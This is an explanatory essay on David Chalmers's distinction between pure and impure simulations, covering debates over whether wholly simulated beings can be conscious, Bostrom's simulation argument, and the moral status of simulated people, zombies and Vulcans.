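# Chalmers on pure and impure simulations and the moral status of digital minds

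## The distinction and what is real in each kind of simulation

A pure simulation is a computer simulation in which everything is simulated, including its inhabitants' brains. An impure simulation has at least one inhabitant with a biological brain outside the computer, as Neo has in the 1999 film *The Matrix*. The terms come from *Reality+* (2022), by the philosopher David Chalmers.

The book's main claim is that virtual reality is genuine reality. Chalmers argues that objects in a virtual world exist and that people can lead good lives among them. He also takes seriously the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. He says we cannot know that the hypothesis is false, but he does not say it is true.

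A being is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that being. A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. Humans have full moral status, and a being that matters, but less than a human, has partial status. In a 2022 Nautilus interview, *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, Chalmers puts a being without consciousness on the same moral level as a rock. The kind of simulation therefore matters morally. Hardly anyone doubts that a person with a living brain is conscious, even if that brain is plugged into a simulation. But philosophers dispute whether a wholly simulated person would be conscious, and what we would owe such a person depends largely on the answer.

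### Biosims and pure sims

*Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, published in Nautilus, is an excerpt from the chapter in which Chalmers defines his terms. For Chalmers, being in a simulation means interacting with it. A person's sensory inputs come from the simulation, and their motor outputs, the signals that move a body, go back to it. The person's physical location doesn't matter. Neo's brain sits in a pod in an unsimulated world, but he is in the Matrix until he takes the red pill, because everything he sees comes from it and everything he does happens there.

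Chalmers calls anyone in a simulation a sim. A biosim has a biological brain outside the simulation, while a pure sim is wholly simulated, including its brain. A mixed simulation contains both kinds of sim.

| Inhabitant | Where the example comes from | Kind of sim | Kind of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo | *The Matrix* | Biosim | Mixed |
| Agent Smith | *The Matrix* | Pure sim | Mixed |
| A brain in a vat, wired to a computer | Philosophers' thought experiment | Biosim | Impure |
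| Most of the people in *Simulacron-3* | Daniel Galouye's 1964 novel | Pure sim | Pure, as long as nobody connects from outside |
| Guy, a nonplayer character in a video game | The 2021 film *Free Guy* | Pure sim | Mixed |
| Molotov Girl, a human player of the same game | *Free Guy* | Biosim | Mixed |

Every mixed simulation is also impure, since it includes biosims. The moral problem is easiest to see in mixed simulations. A biosim and a pure sim could sit at the same simulated table and behave identically, yet the biosim's moral status would be beyond dispute while the pure sim's would depend on which theory of consciousness is correct.

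Chalmers discussed both kinds of simulation long before he named them. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), an essay for the film's official website, he takes the brain in a vat as the standard case and treats Agent Smith, who is "entirely computational", as an exception. In a note at the end, he considers a simulation with no attached brains, in which the creators simulate brains, and minds emerge from the program.

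Barry Dainton had made a similar distinction a year earlier in *Innocence Lost* (2002). "Hard" simulations produce experience by tampering directly with a brain, while in "soft" ones, software on a computer generates the stream of consciousness. Dainton applies this to characters in *The Matrix*, classing the ordinary humans as hard cases and the agents as soft ones. Because both share a single virtual environment, his example is in effect a mixed simulation, though he doesn't use that term.

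The two distinctions do not match exactly, though. Dainton classifies ways of producing experience, so a soft simulation is conscious by definition, and a drug that induced a controlled hallucination would count as a hard simulation even with no computer involved. Chalmers classifies inhabitants by whether their brains are simulated, so an inhabitant with a simulated brain would count as a pure sim even if it had no experience. Dainton did anticipate the dispute over consciousness, arguing that hard simulations are possible on more or less any theory of the mind, whereas soft ones require that a running program can be conscious.

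Chalmers expects impure simulations to be more common at first, because we already know how to connect people to simulations but do not yet know how to simulate people. In the long run, he thinks pure simulations may well become more common, because they need only the right program. Every biosim needs a brain, the supply of brains is finite, and connecting them may be difficult. He made much the same point in the 2003 essay, adding that creators of pure simulations have no brains to maintain.

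The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks hooking a person up to a simulation is harder than talk of virtual reality implies. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) argues that vision is a misleading model. A skateboard crash, for example, involves jolts, scrapes and the feeling of tangled limbs, which arise from effects on sensors all over the body. If he is right, impure simulations may for a long time be good at sight and sound and poor at everything else, which would strengthen the long-run case for pure ones. But that case depends on someone working out how to simulate a person, and Godfrey-Smith questions whether that is feasible too, as Chalmers (2024) notes in a reply to him.

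Chalmers also uses impure simulations in his argument that nobody can prove they are not in a simulation. Readers might object that a simulated brain would have no experience, whereas they plainly do. To avoid this objection, Chalmers asks them to imagine that they are biosims, with ordinary brains that are presumably conscious in the ordinary way. Someone who believes that consciousness must be biological can then rule out being a purely simulated being like Agent Smith, but not a biosim like Neo. In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) reach a related conclusion from panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. They argue that if panpsychism is true, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a brain in a vat.

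### Simulation realism

Chalmers holds simulation realism, the view that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are still real. They would be made of bits, where we might have thought they were made of atoms and nothing deeper. He thinks the child in *The Matrix* who tells Neo that there is no spoon should have said that there is a digital spoon.

The argument depends on what it takes to be a physical thing. Physics describes how photons move, what they interact with and what effects they have. On Chalmers's view, it leaves open what, if anything, underlies this behavior. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers argues from two premises: photons are whatever plays the photon role, and if we are in a simulation, digital entities play that role. It follows that if we are in a simulation, photons are digital entities, and so they exist.

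Chalmers applies the same argument to a whole universe. He compares an unsimulated universe with a simulation of it that has the same structure, meaning the same pattern of causes and effects. He holds that physical theories describe only structure, so if our theories would be true in the first universe, they would also be true in the second.

A critic could accept all that and still deny that a computer contains this structure, since a written description of a fire has none of a fire's causal structure. Chalmers answers that to run a program, a machine must have concrete states, such as voltages, that correspond to the program's formal states and cause one another to change in the matching pattern. The match must also hold for what would have happened had the states been different. A running simulation is therefore itself a causal process. When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus suggested that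 people in a matrix would be wrong to believe that germs cause disease, Chalmers replied that virtual germs really do cause virtual disease in the computer.

Chalmers argued for realism differently in his 2003 essay. He held that being in a lifelong Matrix-style simulation amounts to three claims being true together: computation underlies physics, beings outside our space and time created our world, and our minds lie outside that world while interacting with it. None of these claims should make anyone doubt that they have hands. Many people already believe that a god created the universe, or that they have an immaterial soul, and still believe that tables exist. Chalmers concluded that the three claims together are no more threatening to such ordinary beliefs than they are separately. If we were in such a simulation, tables would still exist, but their underlying nature would be surprising.

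Neo's body in the pod is bald, but when he thinks inside the Matrix that he has hair, Chalmers counts the thought as true, because Neo's word "hair" has always referred to the digital hair he sees around him. This argument depends on Neo having lived in the Matrix for a long time. Someone who was connected only yesterday and now seems to be in a Las Vegas casino is mistaken, because their words still refer to the world in which they grew up. This kind of error is a risk for biosims who once lived outside the simulation, but not for pure sims who have never existed anywhere else.

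Otherwise the kind of simulation makes no difference to the objects. A table is a pattern of bits in both the Matrix and *Simulacron-3*, whether or not the person sitting at it has a biological brain. The three-part claim of 2003 applies to pure simulations if we remove only its third part, about minds outside the world.

Chalmers also required in 2003 that the computation be connected in the right way to somebody's experiences, and he said that a program with nobody connected to it is just a simulation. Biosims bring their own experience to the simulation, but a pure simulation can meet this condition only if its simulated inhabitants have experiences. This does not undermine realism about our own world, since we are conscious and would meet the condition ourselves. But the case for realism in a pure simulation relies on the possibility of simulated consciousness.

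Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke both object to the argument's treatment of space, and Chalmers replies in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024). Horgan holds that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties. A brain in a vat ascribes those properties to the things around it, but nothing in the computer has them, so its beliefs are false. Chalmers concedes that experience presents a simple, absolute, Euclidean space and that a simulation contains no such thing, but according to modern physics, neither does the ordinary world. We can accept relativity and still say that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. Peacocke objects that something can play the role of space without being space. He imagines a two-dimensional world of sounds that interact only when they are close in pitch. Pitch plays part of the role of a third dimension there, yet it is not spatial. Chalmers answers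 that if we discovered that one of our own three dimensions had been pitch all along, and that it caused our experiences of distance, we would say we had learned what space is partly made of. He admits that the case is less clear if pitch plays no part in spatial experience. This is a significant concession because it suggests that the role of space may be impossible to specify without mentioning experience, but it does little to weaken realism about a world with conscious observers.

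Chalmers's realism about objects does not extend to other people's minds. He holds that words such as "friend" and "experience" do not change their reference with the speaker's surroundings the way "hair" does. He writes that he is a structuralist about the physical world but not about consciousness. Anything that plays the role of a table is a table, but something could, at least in principle, play the role of a conscious person without being one. If every inhabitant of a Matrix is a biosim, Neo's belief that his friends have experiences is as safe as yours, but in a pure simulation it is true only if computation can produce consciousness.

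### Where the mind sits

The two kinds of simulation also differ in how minds relate to the simulated physics. René Descartes held that mind and body are distinct things that act on each other, a view now known as Cartesian dualism. If he had grown up inside the video game Minecraft, with his brain in a vat outside and wired to the game, he would have been right about himself. His mind would be outside the game and would not obey its physics as his body in the game did, but it would receive signals from that body and send commands back.

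Some philosophers have thought that this interaction is incoherent. Chalmers points out in the 2003 essay that a matrix gives a straightforward causal explanation of how it would work. Descartes would be wrong only if he added that his mind involved no matter of any kind, because it is an ordinary brain in the world outside the simulation.

In a note, Chalmers works through some odd consequences of this arrangement. Doctors in the simulation who open a skull should find a brain, so the creators will probably include a simulated one and keep it in step with the biological one. The creators could let only the biological brain's outputs move the body, in which case the mind would control the body much as Descartes thought. They could instead use only the simulated brain's outputs. The person's mind would then have no effect on the simulated world, though nobody would notice as long as the two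 brains stayed in step. They could also average the two brains' outputs. If computation is enough for a mind, the simulated brain may also have a mind, which raises the question of which one is yours.

In a pure simulation with simulated brains, the creators simulate the physics, the physics produces brains, and the brains produce thought and behavior. A scientist in such a world who examined a brain would find that its workings explained its owner's behavior, and would have no reason to look for a mind outside the physical world. Cartesian dualism would be false there, as most scientists think it is here.

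Pure sims, like biosims, can have minds outside the simulated physics. Chalmers gives an example in an earlier note of about a page, *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True* (1990). It describes a design familiar from research on artificial life, in which programmers build simple simulated creatures and let them evolve. One part of the program runs an environment, and another models the creatures' thinking and controls how they move through it. Chalmers asks what would happen if the creatures evolved until they were sophisticated and rational.

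They would study their surroundings, find regularities, arrive at laws of physics, and then wonder whether the same laws governed them. This would seem plausible but be false, because their thinking runs on separate code that they cannot observe. If they looked inside their heads, they would find them empty. Physical causation would seem to break down around every head, and no research would reveal the missing mechanism. They might well conclude that they had immaterial minds. In the 2003 essay, Chalmers returns to these creatures and says that they would be dualists and that they would be correct.

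Nothing about the creatures of 1990 is biological, so they are pure sims, and their world is a pure simulation. Yet, like Descartes in Minecraft, they are outside the physics of that world. Being simulated is therefore different from being inside the simulated physics. A biosim is neither simulated nor inside that physics, while a person with a simulated brain is both.

Characters like these may be more common than people with simulated brains. Guy in *Free Guy* is presumably one of them, since a game can determine what a nonplayer character does next without simulating his neurons. Chalmers's main argument that a pure sim could be conscious starts with a human brain and replaces its neurons one at a time with silicon chips. That process does not obviously lead to a being that never had a simulated brain, so the argument may not extend to these characters.

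## Whether wholly simulated beings can be conscious

Unlike a biosim, a pure sim can't be assumed to be conscious without argument, even if every neuron in its brain is simulated. Chalmers told Nautilus that a simulated human brain would have the same kind of consciousness as the original, though he called the question open and controversial.

Chalmers's view rests on substrate independence, the idea that consciousness depends on how a system is organized, whatever it is made of. Chalmers (1995) gives a precise version in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states and any inputs determine what happens next. Chalmers holds that if two systems share this organization in enough detail to determine how they would behave in any situation, and one of them is conscious,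 the other has exactly the same kind of experience. He thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain.

This is compatible with Chalmers's view that something could in principle play the role of a conscious person without being conscious. He grants that we can coherently imagine a system with our organization and no experience, just as we can imagine a world in which relativity is false, but he denies that the laws of nature in our world allow one.

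Intuition doesn't settle whether simulated beings can be conscious. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to work like a brain, and John Searle imagined water pipes organized the same way. Both found it absurd that such systems could be conscious. Chalmers replies that it seems just as absurd that a hundred billion neurons should produce consciousness, yet they do.

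### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers tries to get past this stand-off with a thought experiment. You are at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a silicon chip that does the same job. Converters turn electrical and chemical signals from neighboring neurons into digital form, the chip computes a response, and other converters turn that response back into signals the neurons can use. The surgeons then replace a neighboring neuron. The two chips can communicate digitally, so the surgeons remove the converters between them. They continue until no neurons are left. At every stage the parts affect one another in the same pattern as before, so you keep cheering and complaining about your headache.

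Your experience could do one of three things during all this: vanish suddenly, fade away, or stay.

If consciousness vanished suddenly as chips replaced your neurons one by one, the replacement of a single neuron would end it. Surgeons could then turn your entire experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre. Any particular point for the change would be arbitrary, and no known fundamental law contains such a jump. Small causes can have very large effects in some physical systems, but the effects still vary continuously with the causes. If consciousness behaved like those systems, it would fade rather than vanish suddenly.

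If your experience faded, at some point there would be a person with a half-silicon brain and only dim experience, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sees a washed-out pink where you saw bright red and feels a faint twinge where you had a headache. But his brain is organized exactly as yours was, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains of the pain. If belief is a matter of how the brain functions, he also believes what he says. Joe is therefore wrong about nearly everything he experiences, even though he is rational and paying attention.

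Chalmers thinks we have no good reason to believe that someone like Joe could exist. When we fall asleep, our experience fades, but so does our ability to discriminate and report. Some patients insist they have visual experiences when they probably have none, but their capacity to form beliefs is impaired, while Joe's is as good as anyone's. Block objects that this begs the question. If Joe's introspection is wrong about everything, it is natural to call it malfunctioning, and Chalmers can deny this only by assuming that a brain with normal organization must be healthy.

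Searle thought that a patient might notice his experience fading as chips replaced his neurons. He imagined someone who is going blind, wants to cry out, and hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in this brain could be the patient's horror, because the remaining neurons work as they always did and the chips do what the replaced neurons did. The patient's new beliefs would therefore have to be unconnected to anything that happens in the brain.

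That leaves the possibility that experience stays. Chalmers admits that he has not proved this, and that an opponent can still accept Joe or the sudden blackout, however implausible they seem. The argument also shows only that the silicon brain would have some experience. It might see blue where you saw red. To rule this out, Chalmers imagines a switch between part of your brain and a silicon backup with the same organization. If the backup produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change your experience from red to blue and back without your noticing.

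### From many chips to one program

In the Nautilus interview, Chalmers describes the all-silicon brain as "akin to a simulation of the original brain" and concludes that a simulated brain would be conscious too. This combines two steps, replacing neurons with chips and replacing the chips with a program. A brain made of chips still has billions of separate parts, all working at once and each acting directly on its neighbors. On an ordinary computer, a simulated brain is a large set of numbers in memory, which a shared processor updates in turn. Someone could accept that consciousness would survive the change of material in the first step and still doubt that it would survive the change in how the parts interact in the second.

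Chalmers did argue for the move in 1995. He replaces the neurons with tiny people who each do one neuron's job. Fewer and fewer people then cover the neurons, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work with an enormous stack of notes. This person corresponds to a computer's processor and the notes to its memory. If the marks on paper still affect one another in the pattern that the neurons did, the earlier reasoning applies again, because any loss of experience along the way would produce another Joe or another sudden blackout. Chalmers doesn't think the person handling the notes would have the experiences, since that person only helps the marks affect one another.

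The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch deny that a conventional computer could be conscious, whatever program it runs. Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to integrated information (Φ), a measure of how far a system's parts influence one another as a whole. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), Chalmers summarizes their objection that a conventional computer runs everything through a serial core, and this bottleneck deprives it of integrated information. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel adds that engineers build standard computers out of modules that hand finished results to one another. On Tononi's theory, several modules might each have a little consciousness, but the machine as a whole would have nothing like a human's.

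Chalmers doubts that the bottleneck matters. The program still contains some 84 billion interacting simulated neurons, and he regards the processor that mediates between them as an implementation detail. He adds that if Tononi and Koch are right, they have discovered that consciousness needs a parallel organization, which simulators can provide by using parallel hardware. Substrate independence would survive, because consciousness would still depend on organization. But this is a large concession, because two copies of the same pure sim could say and do the same things while only the one on the right kind of machine was conscious.

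The story of the tiny people is unlikely to persuade a supporter of Tononi's theory. It relies on a sudden blackout being too strange to accept, but Schwitzgebel points out that standard versions of the theory already imply that any amount of consciousness can appear or vanish when a single bit changes in a system's surroundings. This implication can equally count against the theory. Other problems are that nobody can calculate Φ for most systems, and that the theory implies a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human.

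A pure sim also lacks the spectator's biological body, and its sensory inputs come from a computer. The source of the inputs matters less than it may seem to, because a biosim's inputs come from a computer too.

### The case for living cells

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, objects to the first stage of the thought experiment, when chips replace neurons. He points out that brains do more than send spikes from neuron to neuron. Ions also move rhythmically across cell membranes, producing electrical oscillations over large areas. He follows the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, who thinks that oscillations and spikes influence each other and that both matter to experience. A neuron that fires slightly later may join the activity of a different group of neurons. Godfrey-Smith says he would bet on this picture.

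If he is right about the brain, no chip will ever match a neuron exactly. Each replacement will change the timing of events in the brain and also change behavior, at first by a millisecond or by a millimeter in a hand's movement. Since the thought experiment assumes that behavior stays the same, he sees no reason to conclude that experience does. He also distinguishes representing a process from realizing it. A computer that quickly writes values to a grid of memory addresses represents the oscillations, but in his view experience requires the process itself or a copy of it in a different material, with the right relations between its parts.

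Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that brains are noisy. Any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond later, so human behavior cannot depend on perfect timing, and a simulation needs only as much precision as the noise allows. His argument requires humanlike behavior, without anomalies such as people reporting that their experience is fading. Godfrey-Smith answers that he was criticizing *Reality+* itself, where Chalmers argues from "perfect" simulations that would behave exactly like the original.

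The point about noise seems right, and the argument doesn't require perfection. A discrepancy of a few milliseconds would not let Joe notice that his world had gone dim, so he would still be massively mistaken. The argument would fail only if small discrepancies added up to large changes in how people think and act.

Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith disagree less about oscillations than it first appears. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a computer could represent oscillations. Chalmers says it would do more than represent them, because parts of the computer would really affect one another in an oscillating pattern. Their remaining disagreement is about how abstract a pattern can be and still produce experience. Chalmers calls biological views serious possibilities, and Godfrey-Smith calls his own view speculative.

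Schwitzgebel reports a more detailed version of the worry about chips, from the philosopher Rosa Cao. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which differ in the chemicals they respond to. Nitric oxide passes straight through the membrane and acts on structures inside the cell. The chemicals in the blood also matter, as do the glial cells that support the neurons. A device that reproduced all this would probably have to be another neuron. Chalmers had already answered this kind of objection in 1995. If no silicon part can do a neuron's job, his principle is unaffected, because it concerns only systems that share a brain's organization. But the principle then supports consciousness in a pure sim only if a silicon system can have that organization.

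The biological details Cao raises are a bigger problem for chips than for programs, because a chip has to fit into a living brain and exchange real chemicals with it. A program can simulate the nitric oxide and the blood along with everything else. But going straight to a simulation, without the chips, leaves out the series of small changes that was supposed to show the simulation would be conscious.

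In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, a careful defense of the biological view, Mogensen (2025) grants that the chips would work but looks for an outcome that Chalmers left out. Suppose that an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity, just as water has to be H2O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether the thing that has the pattern still counts as a brain. "Brain" is a vague word, like "heap", so there is no exact point at which it stops applying.

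On this account, it is indeterminate halfway through whether Joe has your vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience. He doesn't see pink while believing that he sees red, so he isn't systematically mistaken. By the end, the system definitely has no experience, but there is no single neuron whose removal ends his experience. Mogensen thus avoids both outcomes that Chalmers found incredible.

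Mogensen needs two assumptions that many would contest. One is that consciousness has vague boundaries. Schwitzgebel lists the opposite, that an experience is always either definitely present or definitely absent, among ten features that might be essential to consciousness. The other assumption is that conscious activity involves the brain as a whole, which some neuroscientists deny. Mogensen shows that someone who thinks silicon brains would be unconscious doesn't have to accept that someone like Joe is possible, though he doesn't claim to show that such brains would be unconscious. This matters because, as he notes, Chalmers now considers fading qualia a stronger argument than the one about the switch.

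Another biological proposal, held by the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Evan Thompson, is that consciousness requires autopoiesis, the process by which living things continually rebuild their own parts and maintain a boundary with their surroundings. Schwitzgebel finds no developed explanation of why something without autopoiesis couldn't be conscious. He adds that a solar-powered robot could be autopoietic, by replacing its faulty parts and resealing its shell. A pure sim's simulated body may heal its simulated wounds, but the computer running it doesn't rebuild itself, so a defender of Seth and Thompson could accept that the robot meets their requirement and still deny that the sim does.

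Schwitzgebel also objects to the replacement argument. If the chips work as intended, the patient will report undimmed experience whether or not any is left, so the reports are not evidence either way. This is a problem for Chalmers's suggestion that real neuron replacement, which he thinks may happen in the coming decades, would supply evidence. It is less of a problem for the 1995 argument, which appeals to how strange it would be for a rational person to be so wrong about their own experience. Schwitzgebel might answer that we should expect introspection to fail during gradual replacement.

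Chalmers offers his own argument that consciousness doesn't depend on every detail of our neurobiology. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if Earth had the only conscious beings in it. Conscious aliens presumably differ from us in some of those details. The argument falls well short of showing that silicon can support consciousness, since evolution might always arrive at some crucial feature that chips lack. He concludes that nobody knows whether a computer can be conscious and that nobody will find out soon.

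### Our own consciousness as evidence

Chalmers accepts on page 277 of *Reality+* that if simulations cannot be conscious, our consciousness shows that we are not pure sims. We might still be biosims, but the best-known argument that we live in a simulation does not apply to biosims.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a statistical argument about whether we are simulated people, or sims. Some fraction of civilizations like ours may survive long enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and some fraction of those may want to. The average number of simulations per civilization, S, is the product of these two fractions and the number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. If each simulation contains as many people as a real history does, the fraction of people who are sims is S / (S + 1). For example, if one civilization in a hundred survives that long, one in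 a hundred of those is interested, and each of these runs a million simulations, then S is 100 and about 99 percent of people are sims. Bostrom concludes that hardly any civilizations survive that long, or hardly any of those that do are interested, or nearly everyone with experiences like ours is a sim.

The step from "most people are sims" to "I am probably a sim" requires a principle of indifference. Under this principle, if 99 percent of beings with experiences like mine are sims, I should be 99 percent confident that I am one, unless I have a special reason to think otherwise. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers compares this to a visitor who knows that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are holograms. She should be 90 percent confident that the zebra in front of her is a hologram, even if it is real.

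The simulation argument counts only beings with experiences like ours, so a simulation full of unconscious people adds nothing to the total. Bostrom deals with this by assuming substrate independence. Chalmers thinks such a disputed claim should not be assumed, and his own version, summarized in the précis of *Reality+*, makes it explicit. He uses "sim blocker" for anything that would prevent humanlike sims from greatly outnumbering humanlike beings outside simulations, and he concludes that either there are sim blockers or we are probably sims. His list of possible sim blockers includes the impossibility of conscious sims, along with extinction, lack of interest and lack of computing power.

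Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith agree that pure sims would probably outnumber biosims. Godfrey-Smith points out that biological simulations take a lot of resources because the bodies need food. In *The Matrix* the machines farm humans for electricity, but feeding humans to generate electricity would make no sense. Only software minds can be run with few resources. And since every biosim needs its own brain, biosims can outnumber other beings with brains only if most of the brains that ever exist are connected to simulations. Someone who concludes that only living brains can be conscious may therefore still be a biosim, but no longer has the statistical reason to suspect it. Summers and Arvan likewise conclude that if panpsychism leaves being a brain in a vat as the only way we could be in a simulation, we probably don't live in one.

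Few people are certain that simulations cannot be conscious, and Chalmers uses this uncertainty against Godfrey-Smith. He identifies two sim blockers in Godfrey-Smith's case: that conscious humanlike sims are impossible, and that nobody will create many of them. Even a skeptic, he says, should give at least 10 percent credence to the denial of each. If the two are independent, then

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

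which leaves a 1 percent chance that most humanlike beings are sims. Chalmers considers that enough to take the simulation hypothesis seriously. In *Reality+* he puts his own figure at 25 percent or more.

As stated, the two conditions can't be independent. If somebody creates many conscious sims, then conscious sims are possible, so an unconditional 10 percent credence that somebody will create them would already be a 10 percent credence that both conditions hold. The calculation makes better sense if the second figure is the chance that somebody creates many conscious sims given that they are possible. Multiplying the two figures then gives 1 percent without assuming independence.

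Godfrey-Smith accepts the first 10 percent and rejects the second. Somebody would have to want to simulate many billions of people in enough detail to include every hot shower and skateboard crash, and then do it. He thinks the chance of this is far below 1 percent. If it were one in a million, the product would be one in ten million, and few people would worry about that. Chalmers offers science as a motive, since simulating universes with different laws would show what kinds of universe are possible. Godfrey-Smith wonders why a research project would need to simulate a whole world when simulating a small region for a short time might be enough.

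Their disagreement is therefore mostly about what simulators would do, and it would no longer matter if somebody built a world of simulated people. The chance that those people were conscious would then depend on the first figure. Godfrey-Smith, a critic of substrate independence, puts that figure at one in ten for humanlike sims in general.

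## Whether simulated people have the same moral status as biological people

In chapter 18 of *Reality+*, Chalmers says it is not acceptable to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He calls this dilemma the simulation trolley problem, after thought experiments in which a runaway trolley is about to kill someone and you can only affect whom it kills.

Chalmers argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain has the same kind of consciousness as the brain itself, and that consciousness is all that matters for moral status. It follows that simulated humans have the same moral status as other humans. Chalmers told Nautilus that to think otherwise would be "a kind of bio-chauvinism".

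Biosims have human brains, so the argument doesn't need the premise about simulated brains for them. For pure sims it does, and there the argument relies on the disputed thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips.

The premise about moral status claims both that a being without consciousness has no moral status and that beings with the same consciousness have the same moral status. The argument that conscious pure sims have the same moral status as biological people needs only the second claim. If pure sims turn out not to be conscious, whether they have any moral status depends on the first claim.

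### Humans, chickens and zombies

Chalmers uses philosophical zombies, beings as much like humans as possible but without consciousness, to test whether moral status requires consciousness. In his thought experiment, a runaway trolley is heading toward a conscious human, and the driver can switch to a track where it will kill five zombies. When he polled people, most said they would switch, but a small minority thought the zombies counted for as much as humans.

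Chalmers then makes the choice more extreme, between saving one conscious chicken and saving a whole planet of humanoid zombies. Some people still save the chicken, which suggests they think a being without consciousness has no moral status. Others save the planet, presumably because they think the zombies' intelligent behavior gives them some status. Chalmers's intuition wavers, but in the book he favors the view that zombies have no moral status. He argues that nothing can be good or bad for a zombie from its own perspective, which makes this a natural conclusion.

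Even if we should save one human over five zombies in a trolley case, it doesn't follow that zombies have no moral status. If we can add up how much lives matter, it follows only that each zombie matters less than a fifth as much as a human.

Chalmers is more cautious in *Sentience and Moral Status*, a paper written after the book. He strongly believes that we should save one conscious human over one zombie, and believes less strongly that we should save the human over five. He remains unsure about the choice between a conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, but says that in practice he would kill the chicken. One reason is moral uncertainty. He says that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a conscious chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. At the same odds, a planet of eight billion zombies would have the expected moral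 weight of eight million chickens.

His other reason is that features besides consciousness may matter. Zombies can arguably be intelligent and rational, and act on goals. Some people also think that trees and forests matter to some degree in their own right, and if a tree does, a zombie presumably does too. Chalmers still thinks there is a strong case that consciousness matters a great deal, but he now thinks the case that it is required for full or partial moral status is weaker. He says it would not be unreasonable to hold that a nonconscious being could have at least partial status.

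### Vulcans and the capacity to suffer

The eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that we should ask whether animals can suffer. Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) inspired the modern animal-rights movement, likewise holds that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. On their view, a conscious being has moral status only if it has affective consciousness, meaning experiences that feel good or bad.

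Chalmers tests this view with philosophical Vulcans, a more extreme version of the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. A philosophical Vulcan sees, hears and thinks consciously but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. It may still want to advance science or help those around it. Chalmers says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, and obviously wrong to kill a planet of them to save one human. He would say the same of a Vulcan that was indifferent to its own survival. He is glad not to be a Vulcan, but he thinks a Vulcan matters about as much as a human.

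The later paper adds an argument that relies less on this intuition. Chalmers imagines humans whose joys and sorrows are all very faint. If these people matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why the tiny difference between faint feelings and none should make a huge moral difference. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range probably matter less than others too, which he also finds monstrous. A follower of Bentham could answer that even faint feelings give a being something at stake, so the difference between faint feelings and none is not tiny. Chalmers's book draws a line between minimal consciousness and none, though it gives a minimally conscious being only minimal status.

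In *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from before the book came out, the host Robert Wiblin suggested that the Vulcan intuition might be unreliable. He said a mind without feelings is so hard to picture that we may unwittingly imagine it having some. He added that we have practical reasons not to attack beings that can fight back or are useful to others. His co-host, Arden Koehler, pointed out that these considerations also apply to zombies, yet she was far more reluctant to kill Vulcans than zombies. Chalmers took the worry about hidden feelings most seriously, since reasoning and acting might always involve some sense of success or failure. But he thought he could imagine a being without significant affect. Much of our experience supports him, since we can look at a building or think about a meeting without feeling good or bad about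 it.

In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Declan Smithies defends a version of Bentham's view that moral status requires the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure. He finds the Vulcan cases intuitively compelling but thinks they lead us to confuse moral status with moral significance, which a thing can have merely because it matters to others. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a valuable artwork for convenience, although on his view neither has moral status. Chalmers replies that we can stipulate that a Vulcan's death affects nobody else, and killing it still seems about as bad as killing a human. This answers the comparison with rainforests, but Smithies also has an argument about what makes a life go well or badly.

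Smithies imagines a creature called the Blob, which drifts on the ocean floor. It has conscious sensations and simple thoughts, such as "That is red", but it can't act, and it doesn't care what it sees or whether it survives. Smithies can't find anything that would make the Blob's life go better or worse for it. He explains this with the resonance constraint, which says that nothing can be good for you unless it connects with something you would find attractive. In his version, a being can be better or worse off only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act, and only attitudes that involve pleasure or displeasure give such reasons. If so, Vulcans have nothing at stake either, however much they do.

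Smithies supports this with Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds, without enjoying it or having any purpose. The habit may explain his behavior, but it gives him no good reason for it. Chalmers answers that Vulcans are different, because a Vulcan physicist judges that advancing science is important. He also cites neuroscientists who argue that separate brain systems produce wanting and liking, and that each can occur without the other. Smithies objects that a judgment of importance provides no reasons beyond those that support it. Chalmers responds that one could raise the same problem about any justified belief, including mathematical beliefs.

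Smithies's Blob, which has conscious thoughts, is a harder case for Chalmers. He is only somewhat inclined to think that simple sensations give a being partial moral status, and he admits that he wavers in the book over whether every conscious being has status. If he had to exclude some conscious beings, he would still grant status to those with conscious feeling, thought or agency, which would include the Blob. He tentatively prefers the view that every conscious being has partial status and every being that consciously thinks has full status. This view seems to imply that the Blob matters as much as a human, though Chalmers grants that full status may need further conditions, because animals may also have conscious thoughts.

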